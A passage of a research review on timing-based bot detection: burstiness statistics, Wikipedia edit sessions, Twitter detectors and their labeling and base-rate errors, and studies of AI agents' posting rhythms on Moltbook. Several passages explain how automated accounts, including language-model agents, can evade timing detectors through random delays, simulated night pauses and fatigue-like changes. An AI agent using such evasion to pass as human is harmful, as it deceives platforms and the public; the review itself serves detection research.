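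If daily and weekly cycles were the only cause of bursts, removing them would leave random timing. Jo, Karsai and colleagues tried this in *Circadian pattern and burstiness in mobile phone communication* (2011), using 322 million calls by 5.2 million customers of a European phone company over 119 days. They stretched the hours in which a user usually made many calls and compressed the quiet ones. An hour with twice the average number of calls counted as two hours, and a quiet hour of the night counted as almost no time. On this adjusted clock, the user was equally active at all times of the week.

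Removing the weekly pattern, which includes the daily one, weakened the bursts but did not eliminate them. B fell from 0.202 to 0.174 for a user with 200 calls and from 0.469 to 0.254 for a user with 3,197 calls. Jo and colleagues describe the effect as small, although the second user's B fell by almost half. Some of that drop may be an artifact. They estimated each user's weekly pattern from 17 weeks of the user's own calls, so the pattern contains some of the bursts that should remain after its removal. When they used the average pattern of users with the same number of calls, B fell only slightly, but an average pattern fits each person's hours less well and may leave part of the cycle in place.

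The result rules out cycles as the only cause of bursts, but it does not decide between the two models. The cascades that Malmgren and colleagues describe would remain after the change of clock, because calls a minute apart would still be close together. *Universal features of correlated bursty behaviour* (2011) found that long runs of phone calls do persist after the same correction. Jo and colleagues consider people's choice among tasks a possible cause of the remaining bursts, a more cautious conclusion than Barabási's.

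In a further test, Gandica, Carvalho and colleagues (2016), in *On the origin of burstiness in human behavior*, grouped the intervals between edits by two very active Wikipedia editors according to the hour of the day. The intervals had nearly the same distribution in each of the 17 hours with enough data, although the number of edits changed greatly from hour to hour. Gandica and colleagues suggest that starting to edit takes a lot of effort, which varies with the time of day, and that continuing takes little. The comparison includes only intervals of up to a few hours, so it applies to bursts within the day and provides little evidence about the long gaps that nights and weekends cause.

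Other people can also set off a burst. Choi, Hiraoka and Jo (2020), in *Individual-driven versus interaction-driven burstiness in human dynamics*, examined 697 Wikipedia articles with more than 10,000 edits each. For every editor who had made at least 1% of an article's edits, they counted how often the editor started a burst of edits and how often the editor joined someone else's. They repeated the count for every relevant definition of a burst, from short gaps to long ones, and averaged the results into a score from 0 to 1. One editor with 559 edits to an article scored about 0.45, which means that this editor's timing depended partly on when other people edited.

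### Edit sessions on Wikipedia

An analyst needs a rule for where one burst ends and the next begins. In *Using Edit Sessions to Measure Participation in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) define a session as a run of edits, each made less than an hour after the previous one. They wanted to estimate how much time volunteers spend on Wikipedia, because the number of edits is a poor measure of the work involved.

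Geiger and Halfaker checked the one-hour cutoff on a random sample of a million edits to the English Wikipedia. Excluding bots, unregistered users and each editor's first edit left 821,749 intervals. On a logarithmic scale, the intervals formed separate humps, which they fitted with log-normal curves (bell curves for the logarithm of the interval). Three curves fitted much better than two. The three cover intervals of minutes within a session, days between sessions, and months when editors take what they call a wikibreak. An hour lies just below the point where the first two curves cross. The curves hardly moved over the years, despite large changes in Wikipedia's rules, software and number of editors.

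With this cutoff, the 423 million edits that people made between January 2001 and April 2012 fall into 114 million sessions. To estimate how long a session lasted, Geiger and Halfaker took the time from the first edit to the last and added 430 seconds, the average interval between edits within sessions, to account for the work before the first edit. The median session lasted 10 minutes, and 83.4% lasted less than half an hour. The longest session they describe lasted 1,251 minutes, or nearly 21 hours, in December 2006, when one editor wrote articles, joined discussions and sent messages without an hour's pause. A detector that treated 20 hours of continuous activity as proof of automation would have misclassified this editor as automated.

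A high editing rate within sessions does not prove automation either. In March 2012, the registered editor with the most edits made 43,997 in about 302 hours of sessions, an average of one every 25 seconds. Another editor spent 403 hours on 1,231 edits, or one every 20 minutes. Geiger and Halfaker note that some editors use tools that prepare similar changes in advance, so that a person can save several a minute. These edits are partly automated, even though a person approves each one.

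The method cannot show what happened between two edits. Someone who edits, goes to lunch and edits again 59 minutes later seems to have worked throughout. Someone with another job who edits for 30 seconds every half hour would appear to work a full day on Wikipedia. Under the same cutoff, a program that acts every 50 minutes has a single endless session, while one that acts every 70 minutes has only single-event sessions.

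In *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time*, Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues (2014) applied the method to other sites and kinds of activity. They also reported that, of the three Wikipedia curves, the first is centred at just under two minutes and accounts for 83% of intervals, the second is centred at about 12 hours and accounts for 16%, and the third is centred at about 74 days and accounts for 1%. For each activity they calculated the crossing point, the interval that is equally likely to fall within a session or between two sessions.

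| Activity | Crossing point (minutes) | Quality of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Searches on AOL | 115 | Clear |
| Changes to OpenStreetMap | 101 | Clear with a third curve for long breaks |
| Edits to Wikipedia | 80 | Clear with a third curve for long breaks |
| Page views on Wikimedia's desktop sites | 46 | Clear |
| Page views in Wikimedia's mobile app | 29 | Clear |
| Questions on Stack Overflow | 335 | Poor |
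| Games of League of Legends | 14 | Poor |

Halfaker and colleagues recommend a one-hour cutoff for most activities. They attribute the lower values for page views to records that covered only a month and therefore missed many long gaps. The two poor fits were League of Legends, an online game, and Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer questions. League of Legends players wait about five minutes for the software to find opponents, so the intervals between games reflect the waiting system as well as the players. On Stack Overflow, a good post takes time to write, and users may rarely post twice in one sitting. An organization that needs half a day for each decision would probably resemble Stack Overflow more than Wikipedia, and a one-hour cutoff would then split its record into single events.

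The same study shows how software can stand out from the human pattern. The histogram of page views on Wikimedia's mobile sites had a tall spike at exactly 18 minutes. Halfaker and colleagues traced it to a few users who were probably automated, and removed them. A plot of the intervals can reveal a timer that B would hide, because B combines all the intervals into one number. In the OpenStreetMap data, more than 75% of the changes came less than five seconds after the previous one. The researchers took these for a bulk import and removed them too. Because of these removals, the fitted curves describe users whom the researchers had already judged to be human. They did not measure how often software produces the same curves.

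### Burstiness of the most active editors

Wikipedia's public edit history lets researchers calculate B from far longer records than most sites offer. Gandica and colleagues used ten years of edits to the English edition, up to January 2010, and removed accounts on a list of known bots. Editors with at least 2,000 edits had an average B of 0.770 and an average M of 0.125. At a B of 0.770, the standard deviation of an editor's intervals is more than seven times their mean (r > 7). A record needs at least 61 intervals to reach that value of B.

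Gandica and colleagues shuffled each editor's intervals 100 times to check whether so small an M could be due to chance. The shuffled sequences had an M of practically 0, so the weak memory was not a chance result. They also calculated B separately for four of the most active editors and got 0.617, 0.776, 0.850 and 0.912. When they split each editor's record into ten periods, B was between 0.549 and 0.958 in every period, so changes in the editors' habits over the years do not explain the bursts.

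Karsai and Jo (2024), in *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena*, give similar values for one editor with about 1.1 million edits, whose B is 0.914 and M only 0.017. *Value production in a collaborative environment* (2012) found that the 100 most active editors had far more long intervals than a Poisson process would produce. Gandica, Lambiotte and Carletti (2016), in *What Can Wikipedia Tell Us About the Global or Local Character of Burstiness?*, also found a high B and a small positive M in the Spanish, French and Portuguese editions of Wikipedia. In the English edition, the 20 editors with the highest daily rates had a higher B and a lower M than the rest. The researchers suggest that many of the 20 were administrators who kept out of edit wars, the rapid exchanges in which editors undo each other's changes.

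These values are much higher than those of the phone users, whose B was between 0.2 and 0.5 in the two examples. The length of the records probably explains part of the difference. Ten years of edits can include many breaks of two or three months, while 119 days of calls can hardly include one, and a few very long intervals greatly raise the standard deviation. A threshold for human burstiness based on Wikipedia edits could therefore misclassify ordinary phone users. Gandica and colleagues excluded the bots and did not report their burstiness, so the Wikipedia values describe people's intervals but do not provide a likelihood ratio.

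### Bursts without people

Earthquakes and rainfall are also bursty. Goh and Barabási found that for both, M is about as high as B, so memory contributes much more to their bursts than to people's. Karsai and Jo report bursts in solar flares, neuron firing, animal movements and data packet traffic in computer networks. A positive B shows that events cluster, but many processes produce clusters without human decisions.

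Software can produce bursts in several ways. A program that answers people's requests shows their bursts along with their daily rhythm. The mechanism Barabási proposed for people would work equally well in a program that handles urgent cases first, because the mathematics depends only on the order in which tasks leave the list. If a company's software approved high-value orders first, some orders would wait far longer than the rest, even with no person involved in the approvals.

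Not every person is bursty, either. Jo and colleagues found some phone users with a negative B, whose calls were more regular than random ones. The human heartbeat, which is involuntary, has a B of about −0.7. Regular timing is still the more useful sign of automation, because a person would find it hard to keep nearly equal intervals over hundreds of actions, but an analyst has to look for it within sessions. Over the whole week, the program that posts every ten minutes and stops at night has a B of 0.52. If random delays averaging ten minutes replace the fixed interval, the weekly value barely changes, to 0.53, but B within the day rises from −1 to about 0 and the regularity disappears. The program can also produce bursts within the day simply by switching at random between a fast and a slow rate. Goh and Barabási show that this process can match some of the B and M values of real activity.

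## Bot detectors built on timing, and their errors

Many early Twitter bots ran on simple timers, and the first timing detectors looked for signs of such timers in each account's posts. Later detectors looked for groups of accounts that post at the same times, or for signs of fatigue, which a program would lack. Their builders often reported accuracies above 90%. Critics have since argued that many of these figures reflect how researchers chose and labeled the accounts.

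### Traces of a scheduler

A scheduler is software that starts jobs at set times. Its posts tend to fall on the same minute of the hour or the same second of the minute, a pattern called a scheduler trace. This trace can appear even when the intervals between posts are irregular. For example, a company that schedules posts for 9:00, 11:30 and 16:00 every day leaves gaps of 2.5, 4.5 and 17 hours, but each post goes out within a few seconds of the start of a minute.

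To find such a trace, an analyst keeps only the second of each post's timestamp, from 0 to 59. People rarely time their posts to the second, so their posts should be spread evenly over the minute, apart from random variation. The analyst can check this with the chi-square test used for hourly profiles, with 60 bins instead of 24. If the seconds are random, the chi-square statistic averages 59 and exceeds about 78 one time in twenty.

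If a person posts 200 tweets by hand and a scheduling tool posts another 100 exactly on the minute, about 103 of the 300 tweets would fall in second 0, compared with about five expected by chance. That bin alone would add more than 1,900 to the chi-squared statistic. A burstiness measure would probably not reveal the tool, because the manual tweets interrupt the regular intervals between the scheduled ones.

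Posts can also be spread too evenly. A program that posts every 61 seconds posts one second later in the minute each time, so it uses every second equally often and its total stays close to 0. Random seconds give a total below about 42 only one time in twenty. The test also works on the minute of the hour, but a high total is then weaker evidence of automation, because people post about meetings and broadcasts, which often start on the hour.

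In 2011, researchers tested the minutes and seconds of tweets in this way and judged 16% of active Twitter accounts to be highly automated. They also concluded that 11% of the accounts that seemed to post only through a web browser were automated and disguised the source of their tweets.

A scheduler trace is good evidence that software sent a post, but a person may have written the post hours earlier and chosen the time. The trace is also easy to remove. Adding a random wait of up to a minute before each post spreads the seconds evenly, and a random wait of up to an hour does the same for the minutes.

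The intervals between posts can also suggest automation. In *Measuring bot and human behavioral dynamics*, Pozzana and Ferrara (2018) found that gaps of 10, 15 or 30 minutes between tweets were unusually common. These peaks were much higher for the accounts they classified as bots, but they also appeared for the accounts classified as human. Some of those people may have used scheduling tools, or some of the accounts may have been misclassified bots.

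### Predictable intervals

A program can vary its intervals and still repeat a pattern. In *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts*, Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2012) measured how well an account's past intervals predict the next one. They wanted to separate humans, bots and what they call cyborgs, accounts on which both a person and software post. On a typical cyborg account, a person tweets now and then while a program posts headlines from a favorite news site.

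The method first sorts the intervals into bins, so that a record becomes a sequence of bin numbers. It then calculates the entropy of all runs of m consecutive numbers and subtracts the entropy of the runs of m − 1:

H(X_m | X_1, …, X_{m−1}) = H(X_1, …, X_m) − H(X_1, …, X_{m−1})

Conditional entropy measures the uncertainty that remains about the next interval once the previous m − 1 are known. A program that alternates between waits of 5 and 15 minutes has a burstiness of −0.33, which is only mildly regular. The entropy of a single interval is 1 bit, because both waits are equally common. But the last wait determines the next one, so the conditional entropy is 0.

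Short records distort this measure. In a record of 100 intervals, most runs of five or six bin numbers occur only once, so each interval looks completely predictable from the ones before it, even if the timing is random. Chu and colleagues therefore add a correction equal to the share of runs that occur only once multiplied by the entropy of a single interval. They calculate the corrected value for different run lengths and keep the lowest. They also apply the measure only to accounts with more than 100 tweets.

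They tested it on 6,000 accounts that they had labeled by hand, 2,000 of each kind. Entropy alone classified 82.8% correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The next best feature, the share of tweets with links, reached 74.9%. All the features together reached 96.0%, and the system almost never confused a human with a bot. *Who is Tweeting on Twitter*, a 2010 paper by Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, presented an earlier version that used the same kinds of evidence but combined them more simply.

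Most of the errors involved cyborgs. The system classified 5.1% of them as bots and 3.3% as humans, often because the owner replied to followers by hand, which made the intervals less predictable. Companies owned many of the cyborg accounts, which combined automated posts with replies from employees. When Chu and colleagues applied the system to all 512,407 accounts they had collected, it classified 36.2% as cyborgs and 10.5% as bots. A detector that can only choose between human and bot would misclassify more than a third of these accounts.

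Chu and colleagues expected that bots would struggle to fake the device or program from which they posted. If the 2011 test was right about the accounts that disguised their source, some bots could already do so. Without the device and the links, the system's accuracy fell to 88.9%. Chu and colleagues also noted that a bot could imitate human intervals, but only by posting much less often. This would limit a spammer with one account far more than a spammer with thousands.

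Tavares and Faisal used timing to tell apart the personal, company and bot accounts they studied, according to Discover's *Statistics catch Twitter bots in the act*. Act-M, a detector from 2017, relied only on a model of the intervals between posts. Its reported precision, the share of flagged accounts that were bots, was above 93% on Twitter and 77% on Reddit. Its sensitivity, the share of bots it caught, was 70% on both sites. These are good results for a method that needs no text, but precision depends heavily on the share of tested accounts that are bots.

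### Accounts that act in step

The detectors above examine one account at a time. DeBot, which Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen (2017) describe in *Temporal Patterns in Bot Activities*, compares accounts with each other. If several accounts post at nearly the same moments for long enough, DeBot classifies them all as automated. It needs neither text nor labeled examples. Between August 2015 and February 2017 it flagged about 700,000 accounts.

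Two people can also post at the same moment by coincidence, especially if there are many people. Chavoshi and colleagues estimate the risk with the formula

p = 1 − (1 − qⁿ)(1 − 2qⁿ) … (1 − Nqⁿ)

Here n is the number of consecutive matching posts in one hour, N is the number of active users, and q is the probability that a user acts after seeing another's activity. As in the birthday problem, a chance match is likelier than most people expect because there are so many pairs. With a billion users and a q of 0.25, the probability that at least one pair matches 30 times by chance is about 35%. For 40 matches it is less than one in a million, and Chavoshi and colleagues consider 40 matches in an hour enough to call two accounts bots.

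The result depends on q. If q were 0.5, some pair among a billion users would almost certainly match 40 times by chance. The formula also assumes that users act independently, which is doubtful when many follow the same event. On two days in April 2016, DeBot flagged around 12,000 accounts, most of which supported one of three pop groups in an online vote for the best fans. Chavoshi and colleagues suggest that someone had hired bots to promote the groups or to vote. This is plausible, since enthusiasm alone would hardly produce 40 matching posts in an hour. However, they had no independent evidence of who ran the accounts.

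Accounts that post at different times may still delete tweets at the same times. Over 18.5 hours, the total activity of two accounts that supported a Turkish political party showed no correlation, but they deleted old tweets at exactly the same times. Chavoshi and colleagues think that bots delete so many tweets to look less active. In two hours, bots posted an average of 13.8 tweets and deleted 9.4, while ordinary accounts posted 5.1 and deleted 0.7, so both gained 4.4 tweets. Some bots deleted a tweet every ten minutes, and one deleted up to eight in a second. An analyst who had only the surviving tweets would have missed these deletions.

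*Characterizing Retweet Bots* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2022) provides the best support for comparing accounts, because it used accounts known to be bots. Another researcher, Golbeck, had posted 18 deliberately dull tweets from an account without followers and paid vendors for 100 retweets of each. Of the accounts that delivered the retweets, 862 still existed when Elmas and colleagues collected their histories.

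Individually, most of these bots did not seem hyperactive. They typically waited about an hour between retweets. Only 16% had ever posted more than 50 times in a day, compared with 42% of the human accounts in the study. They were also less likely than people to retweet something within a minute of its publication. But retweets of the posts that customers had paid to promote came an average of 3.4 seconds apart, compared with more than 24 minutes for similarly popular posts that people had retweeted. Comparing retweet times across accounts would have exposed bots that a limit on daily activity missed.

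These figures come from a small number of vendors, who could easily have spread the retweets over several hours. Chavoshi and colleagues also concede that bots can avoid DeBot without much trouble, but they note that it kept finding more than a thousand new bots a day.

Elmas and colleagues also found that many of the 862 accounts had once belonged to ordinary people. Someone seems to have taken them over and used them for retweets between March and August 2017. At least 33 of the owners complained on Twitter that they had been hacked. The full history of such an account mixes a person's timing with a program's, so a detector has to determine when the account was automated as well as whether it was.

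### Changes over a session

People's behavior also changes while they are online. Pozzana and Ferrara collected 16 million tweets from the two weeks before the second round of the 2017 French presidential election and divided them into sessions with the usual one-hour cutoff. They then compared how people and bots tweeted over the course of a session, using about 13,000 human and 1,500 bot sessions of 20 to 25 tweets each.

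As a session went on, people retweeted, replied and mentioned other users more often, and their own tweets became shorter. The bots showed no clear trend in any of these. Pozzana and Ferrara attribute the changes in people's behavior to declining performance and growing social engagement, neither of which they would expect in a program. Random delays between posts would not reproduce this pattern, but a programmer who knew about it could make a bot write shorter tweets and reply more often as a session continued.

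The labels for this comparison came from Botometer, then the best-known bot detector, which scores an account between 0 and 1 using more than a thousand features, including its language, contacts and timing. Pozzana and Ferrara counted the 5% of accounts with the highest scores as bots and those below 0.4 as humans, and left out the rest. They point out that Botometer did not use sessions, so the result does not simply repeat its criteria. Still, if Botometer was wrong about many accounts, the comparison shows a difference between high-scoring and low-scoring accounts rather than between bots and people.

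They also trained several classifiers on a separate, hand-labeled collection. With information about sessions, the best classifiers reached an AUC of 97%, compared with 83% without it. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen bot tweet a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. The benefit of session information is probably overstated, because the test data included the tweets used for training. The session information also included each session's ID, so a classifier could have memorized which sessions belonged to bots. On data held out from training, the average AUC was between 81% and 86%.

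### Bots that fit no common pattern

Detectors rely on features of earlier bots, which new bots may not share. Verkamp and Gupta (2013), in *Five Incidents, One Theme*, examined spam that drowned out political discussion on Twitter during five events in China, Syria, Russia and Mexico in 2011 and 2012. The spam differed so much between events that they could draw few general conclusions, and they found that spammers were learning to imitate human activity closely. The accounts were alike in that spammers had registered them in blocks and given them automatically generated names.

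The largest known failure of this kind involved the Bursty botnet, a group of more than 500,000 Twitter accounts created in February and March 2012. *Discovery of the Twitter Bursty Botnet* (Echeverria, Besel and Zhou, 2017) reports that almost all of their tweets came within two minutes of an account's creation, after which the account stopped tweeting permanently. The average account posted 4.74 tweets, far below the 100 that Chu and colleagues required. That leaves fewer than four intervals between tweets, too few for a useful burstiness value. The accounts were also active too briefly to show a daily or weekly pattern. Nearly all had no followers and followed nobody, whereas many detectors were built on the assumption that bots follow large numbers of people.

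Echeverria and colleagues found the botnet through their earlier discovery of more than 350,000 bots that tweeted quotations from Star Wars novels. They had identified those bots because the locations on the tweets filled two rectangles on the map, including stretches of open sea. The Star Wars bots had also tweeted only in their first few minutes. The researchers then searched for accounts that had posted at least three tweets in their first hour and none afterwards, and plotted when those accounts had been created. The botnet's accounts appeared as sharp spikes above a low, steady rate of accounts from ordinary people who had tried Twitter and given up.

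This method also relied on timing, but it used the creation dates of whole groups of accounts instead of the rhythm of single accounts. Because Echeverria and colleagues defined the botnet partly by its timing, the two-minute pattern cannot by itself confirm that the accounts were bots. The links are better evidence, because 99.9% of more than a million shortened links from one service led to two destinations, a known phishing page and a page that the service had blocked. The researchers also confirmed that bots from both networks could fool an early version of Botometer.

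A single method is unlikely to find all kinds of bots. Once researchers publish a feature that detectors use, bot builders can avoid it. A detector's results therefore apply only to the bots of its time, and few detections may mean that the bots have changed.

### Who decides which accounts are bots

To measure a detector's errors, researchers need accounts already known to be human or automated. They seldom have such accounts, so they usually label accounts by inspection. Chu and colleagues labeled an account human if its tweets contained evidence of original, intelligent and specific content, and treated spam links, duplicate tweets and aggressive following as signs of a bot. They discarded the accounts they could not classify, which probably made the test easier than real use. The classifier also used several of the signs, such as spam and links, as features, so part of its accuracy reflects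 agreement with the labelers' rules.

The labels used to test a bot detector can themselves be based on timing. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) describes rtbust-2019, a collection of Italian accounts in which researchers had identified bots by suspicious patterns in the timing of their retweets. The most accurate detector on that collection also used the time between retweets. The simple rules that Hays and colleagues tried without this information were 71% accurate, 22 percentage points lower. Because the labels relied on timing, the detector's high score shows only that it found what the labelers had looked for. The pattern itself is also open to doubt. The work that introduced it treated retweets within seconds as suspicious, but in data from Elmas and colleagues, people were more likely than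 the purchased bots to retweet within a minute.

Hays and colleagues tested how well simple rules could identify bots in eleven widely used collections of Twitter accounts. On the collection that Pozzana and Ferrara used to train their classifiers, and that *BotShape* also used, a single yes-or-no question was enough for 98% accuracy. One such question was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The genuine accounts had all tweeted it because they came from an earlier project that used Twitter to detect natural disasters. On another collection, checking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, five percentage points below the best detector.

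Rules like these don't work on other collections. When Hays and colleagues trained a classifier on all but one of the collections and tested it on the one left out, its balanced accuracy was between 52% and 62% in seven cases out of ten. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of bots and the percentage of humans classified correctly, and guessing gives 50%. The three better results involved collections with overlapping data or similar methods. The experiment used counts of followers and tweets, without timing, so it does not prove that timing detectors fail in the same way. Still, accuracy measured on one of these collections is poor evidence of how a detector would perform on unfamiliar accounts.

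For *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) closely inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots, and found no social bots among them. They conclude that research based on Botometer has studied false positives. Their definition is narrow. A social bot must be automated and belong to someone who wants to manipulate public opinion, so an automated account that advertises products would not count. They also relied on inspection, as the labelers had, and could have mistaken bots for humans. The retweet bots that Elmas and colleagues studied show that covert automation existed on Twitter, but not that Botometer could find it or that it was common.

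The builders of the detectors had published some of these cautions. In the first paper on Botometer, they warned that its accuracy would probably fall in future because the training data were old. On the tool's website, they advised users not to treat every account above some arbitrary score as a bot, although many studies went on to do so. They also reported that results about how bots and people interact changed little for cutoffs between 0.4 and 0.6. This suggests that the exact cutoff mattered little, but accounts on both sides of it could still be mislabeled. The researchers behind the "earthquake" collection corrected Hays and colleagues about which project the accounts came from, and confirmed that it was work on natural disasters.

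### False positives when bots are rare

Even with perfect labels, a detector that does well in a test can do badly in practice if bots are rarer there. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) measured this effect for Botometer in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*. They collected its scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. The human accounts included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and most of the bots described themselves as bots, so these accounts should have been easy to classify.

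Botometer had an AUC of 0.85 across all the accounts. AUC does not depend on how common bots are, and it stayed the same when Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled the data so that bots made up 15% of accounts, the share they assumed for Twitter as a whole based on earlier work by Botometer's makers. They also calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how precise a detector is at different levels of sensitivity. For a detector that guesses at random, this area equals the share of bots. Botometer's area fell from 0.77 in the original data, where about 40% of the accounts were bots, to 0.50 in the resampled data.

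The result also depended on which humans the bots were compared with. In the resampled data, the second measure was 0.79 when the researchers compared a group of mostly English-language bots with US politicians, but only 0.30 when they compared the same bots with German politicians, although they used a version of the score that was supposed to work in any language. Some politicians also use automated tools, as Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledge, so a high score for a politician's account might reflect real automation even though a person is responsible for it.

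Bots on Wikidata, the database that supplies facts to Wikipedia, can carry a flag, but many bot edits have none. Hall, Terveen and Halfaker (2018), in *Bot detection in Wikidata using behavioral and other informal cues*, trained a classifier to find the unflagged bots from how they edit. Its AUC was 0.985, and its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.845. Both are high, but the second gives a better idea of how many false alarms an investigator would have to sort through. The figures cover all the cues together, so they do not show how much timing contributed. The researchers also checked editing sessions by unregistered contributors and found that unflagged bots can seriously distort studies of human editors.

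A calculation shows why the share of bots matters so much. Suppose that a detector catches 70% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of people. The likelihood ratio of a flag is then 14. Applied to 10,000 accounts, the detector gives these results:

| Share of bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,500 | 250 | 93% |
| 15% | 1,050 | 425 | 71% |
| 5% | 350 | 475 | 42% |
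| 1% | 70 | 495 | 12% |

If one account in twenty is a bot, most of the flagged accounts belong to people. The true share on Twitter was disputed. Hays and colleagues note that the company estimated bots at less than 5% of the users it could earn money from, while Elon Musk, who was negotiating to buy the company, insisted the figure was much higher.

Reported precision is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test accounts are bots. At a sensitivity of 70%, a precision of 93% could come from a detector that wrongly flags 5% of people in a sample where half the accounts are bots. It could also come from a far better detector that wrongly flags only 0.3% of people in a sample where one in twenty accounts is a bot.

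Lowering the false positive rate raises precision more than catching more bots does. If one account in twenty is a bot, a detector that caught every bot but also flagged 5% of people would have a precision of 51%. One that caught 70% of the bots and flagged only 0.5% of people would reach 88%. But to measure a rate that low, researchers need thousands of accounts they know to be human, including the unusual ones that labelers tend to discard.

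A second test can also help if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Two independent flags with a likelihood ratio of 14 each would raise the probability that an account is automated from 5% to 91%. But two tests on the same timestamps, such as entropy and burstiness, will often misclassify the same people. Someone who uses a scheduling tool could fail both. Evidence of another kind, such as shared links or registration in blocks, adds more than a second timing test.

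### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Most of the detectors described here depended on data that is now harder for researchers to get. Chu and colleagues could make up to 20,000 requests an hour because Twitter had approved their account, and DeBot processed about a million tweets a day. Twitter, now called X, ended free access to its data interface in 2023. The loss most affects detectors that compare accounts, because they need nearly simultaneous records from many of them. Outside researchers also have a harder time checking a platform's own figures, because platforms keep their detection systems secret.

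Language models have made text weaker evidence of automation. The labeling rule used by Chu and colleagues classified an account as human if its tweets were original and specific. A program using a language model can now write such tweets about any subject, so labelers following the rule would probably classify it as human. New detectors trained on those labels would then classify such accounts as human too. Duplicate tweets and stock phrases have become less useful evidence for the same reason. Wikipedia's edit tags, which record the use of standard tools, do not necessarily identify text from a language model either.

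Posting times are usually as easy to fake as before, although they may seem more valuable as evidence now because they do not depend on who wrote the text. The program around the language model usually controls when a post goes out, and its builder can add random delays, a quiet night and bursts. Detectors are more likely to catch operators who don't bother to disguise their timing. These may be the majority, as the number of bots DeBot caught each day suggests for its time.

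Research on shopping sites is moving toward evidence that is harder for bot operators to adjust one account at a time. *Non-Intrusive Graph-Based Bot Detection for E-Commerce Using Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2026) deals with bots that collect prices, hoard stock or commit fraud while imitating human browsing. Its model combines behavior within a session with the connections in the site's traffic. On real traffic, it outperformed a strong model that used only session features, and its accuracy fell only modestly when the researchers altered some of the connections to simulate evasion. The comparison used traffic with high-confidence bot labels, so it does not show how well the model would find unrecognized bots.

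## AI agents with irregular timing: the Moltbook studies

Moltbook is an online forum, similar to Reddit, that opened in late January 2026 and reserves posting for AI agents. These are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as reading a page or writing a comment. Researchers on Twitter had tried to tell automated accounts from human ones. Since every Moltbook account should be automated, researchers there instead tried to tell which agents acted on their own and which posted because a person had told them to.

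A person could have written or requested any post that appeared under an agent's name on Moltbook. Within days of the launch, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read the site's database, which showed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. The news site 404 Media reported that the same flaw let people post as any agent. Owners could also direct posts without using the flaw, because an agent will usually post whatever its owner asks it to.

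Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes its heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist. Connecting an agent to Moltbook adds an item to that list. If 30 minutes have passed since the last visit, the agent downloads the site's current instructions and follows them. It looks at recent posts and may then comment or write a post. An agent can also respond outside this schedule, for example when another agent mentions it by name.

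### Sorting agents by the regularity of their posts

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the heartbeat to separate the two groups. An agent's posts should be evenly spaced if its timer triggers them and unevenly spaced if a person prompts it at odd moments. Li collected 226,938 posts from the site's first fourteen days and calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) of each author's intervals between posts. Li excluded comments, which agents often write in reaction to others, and intervals of less than a second, which Li took for duplicate submissions. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 authors had the required five posts.

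| CoV of the intervals | Authors | Share | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

By this measure, 15.3% of the authors were autonomous and 54.8% were under human influence. Li then looked for the origin of six themes that had made headlines, including agents' claims to be conscious, manifestos against humanity and a mock religion called Crustafarianism. For each theme, Li identified the first author to use certain keywords. Three of these authors had a CoV above 1.0, one had a CoV of 0.88, and Li could not classify the other two. Li concluded that people had driven most of the viral stories.

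Four classified authors are too few to support that conclusion. If they were drawn at random from all the classified authors, there would be a 51% chance that none had a CoV below 0.5 and a 39% chance that at least three had one above 1.0. Li also treated a theme as human-seeded if its share of posts fell by more than half after the site's interruption in early February. But the phrase "my human" became almost four times rarer, which Li attributed to the site's own instructions having suggested it, so a theme can evidently fade for reasons other than the absence of people.

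### What a heartbeat does to the intervals

The timer is regular, but an agent does not have to post every time it fires. If an agent posts at a fraction p of its heartbeats, and each choice is independent of the last, the CoV of its intervals is √(1 − p). The CoV is 0 if the agent posts at every heartbeat, 0.71 if it posts at half of them, and 0.95 if it posts at a tenth of them, which is close to the Poisson process's value of 1. It is below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats. Many agents that nobody prompts would therefore fall into Li's unclear group.

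The accounts in the autonomous group do not fit the heartbeat well either. They posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or about once every two hours. Li describes a heartbeat of at least four hours, which allows at most six posts a day if an account posts once per heartbeat. Zerhoudi and colleagues give 30 minutes. They also found six changes to the site's instructions in 40 days, so both figures may have been correct at different times. With a 30-minute heartbeat, an agent that posted 11.3 times a day would post at about a quarter of its heartbeats, and its CoV would be 0.87 if it decided independently each time whether to post. Some owners may have set a separate timer for their agents.

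Other authors may have looked regular by chance. An author with five posts has four intervals, which would have a CoV below 0.5 about 20% of the time if the timing were purely random. (The figure is 13% with the standard deviation formula that divides by n − 1 instead of n.) Li describes no correction for short records, so the autonomous group probably contains many authors whose timing was random. Having only four intervals also limits how high the CoV can be, so no author with five posts could enter the most irregular class, however erratically a person prompted the agent.

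Switching off the computer an agent runs on raises the agent's CoV, just as a programmed night pause does. An agent that posts every hour, but only while its owner's laptop is open from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., has a CoV of 1.75. Li's method would classify it as human-influenced, although its owner only opened and closed the laptop.

### The shutdown as a test

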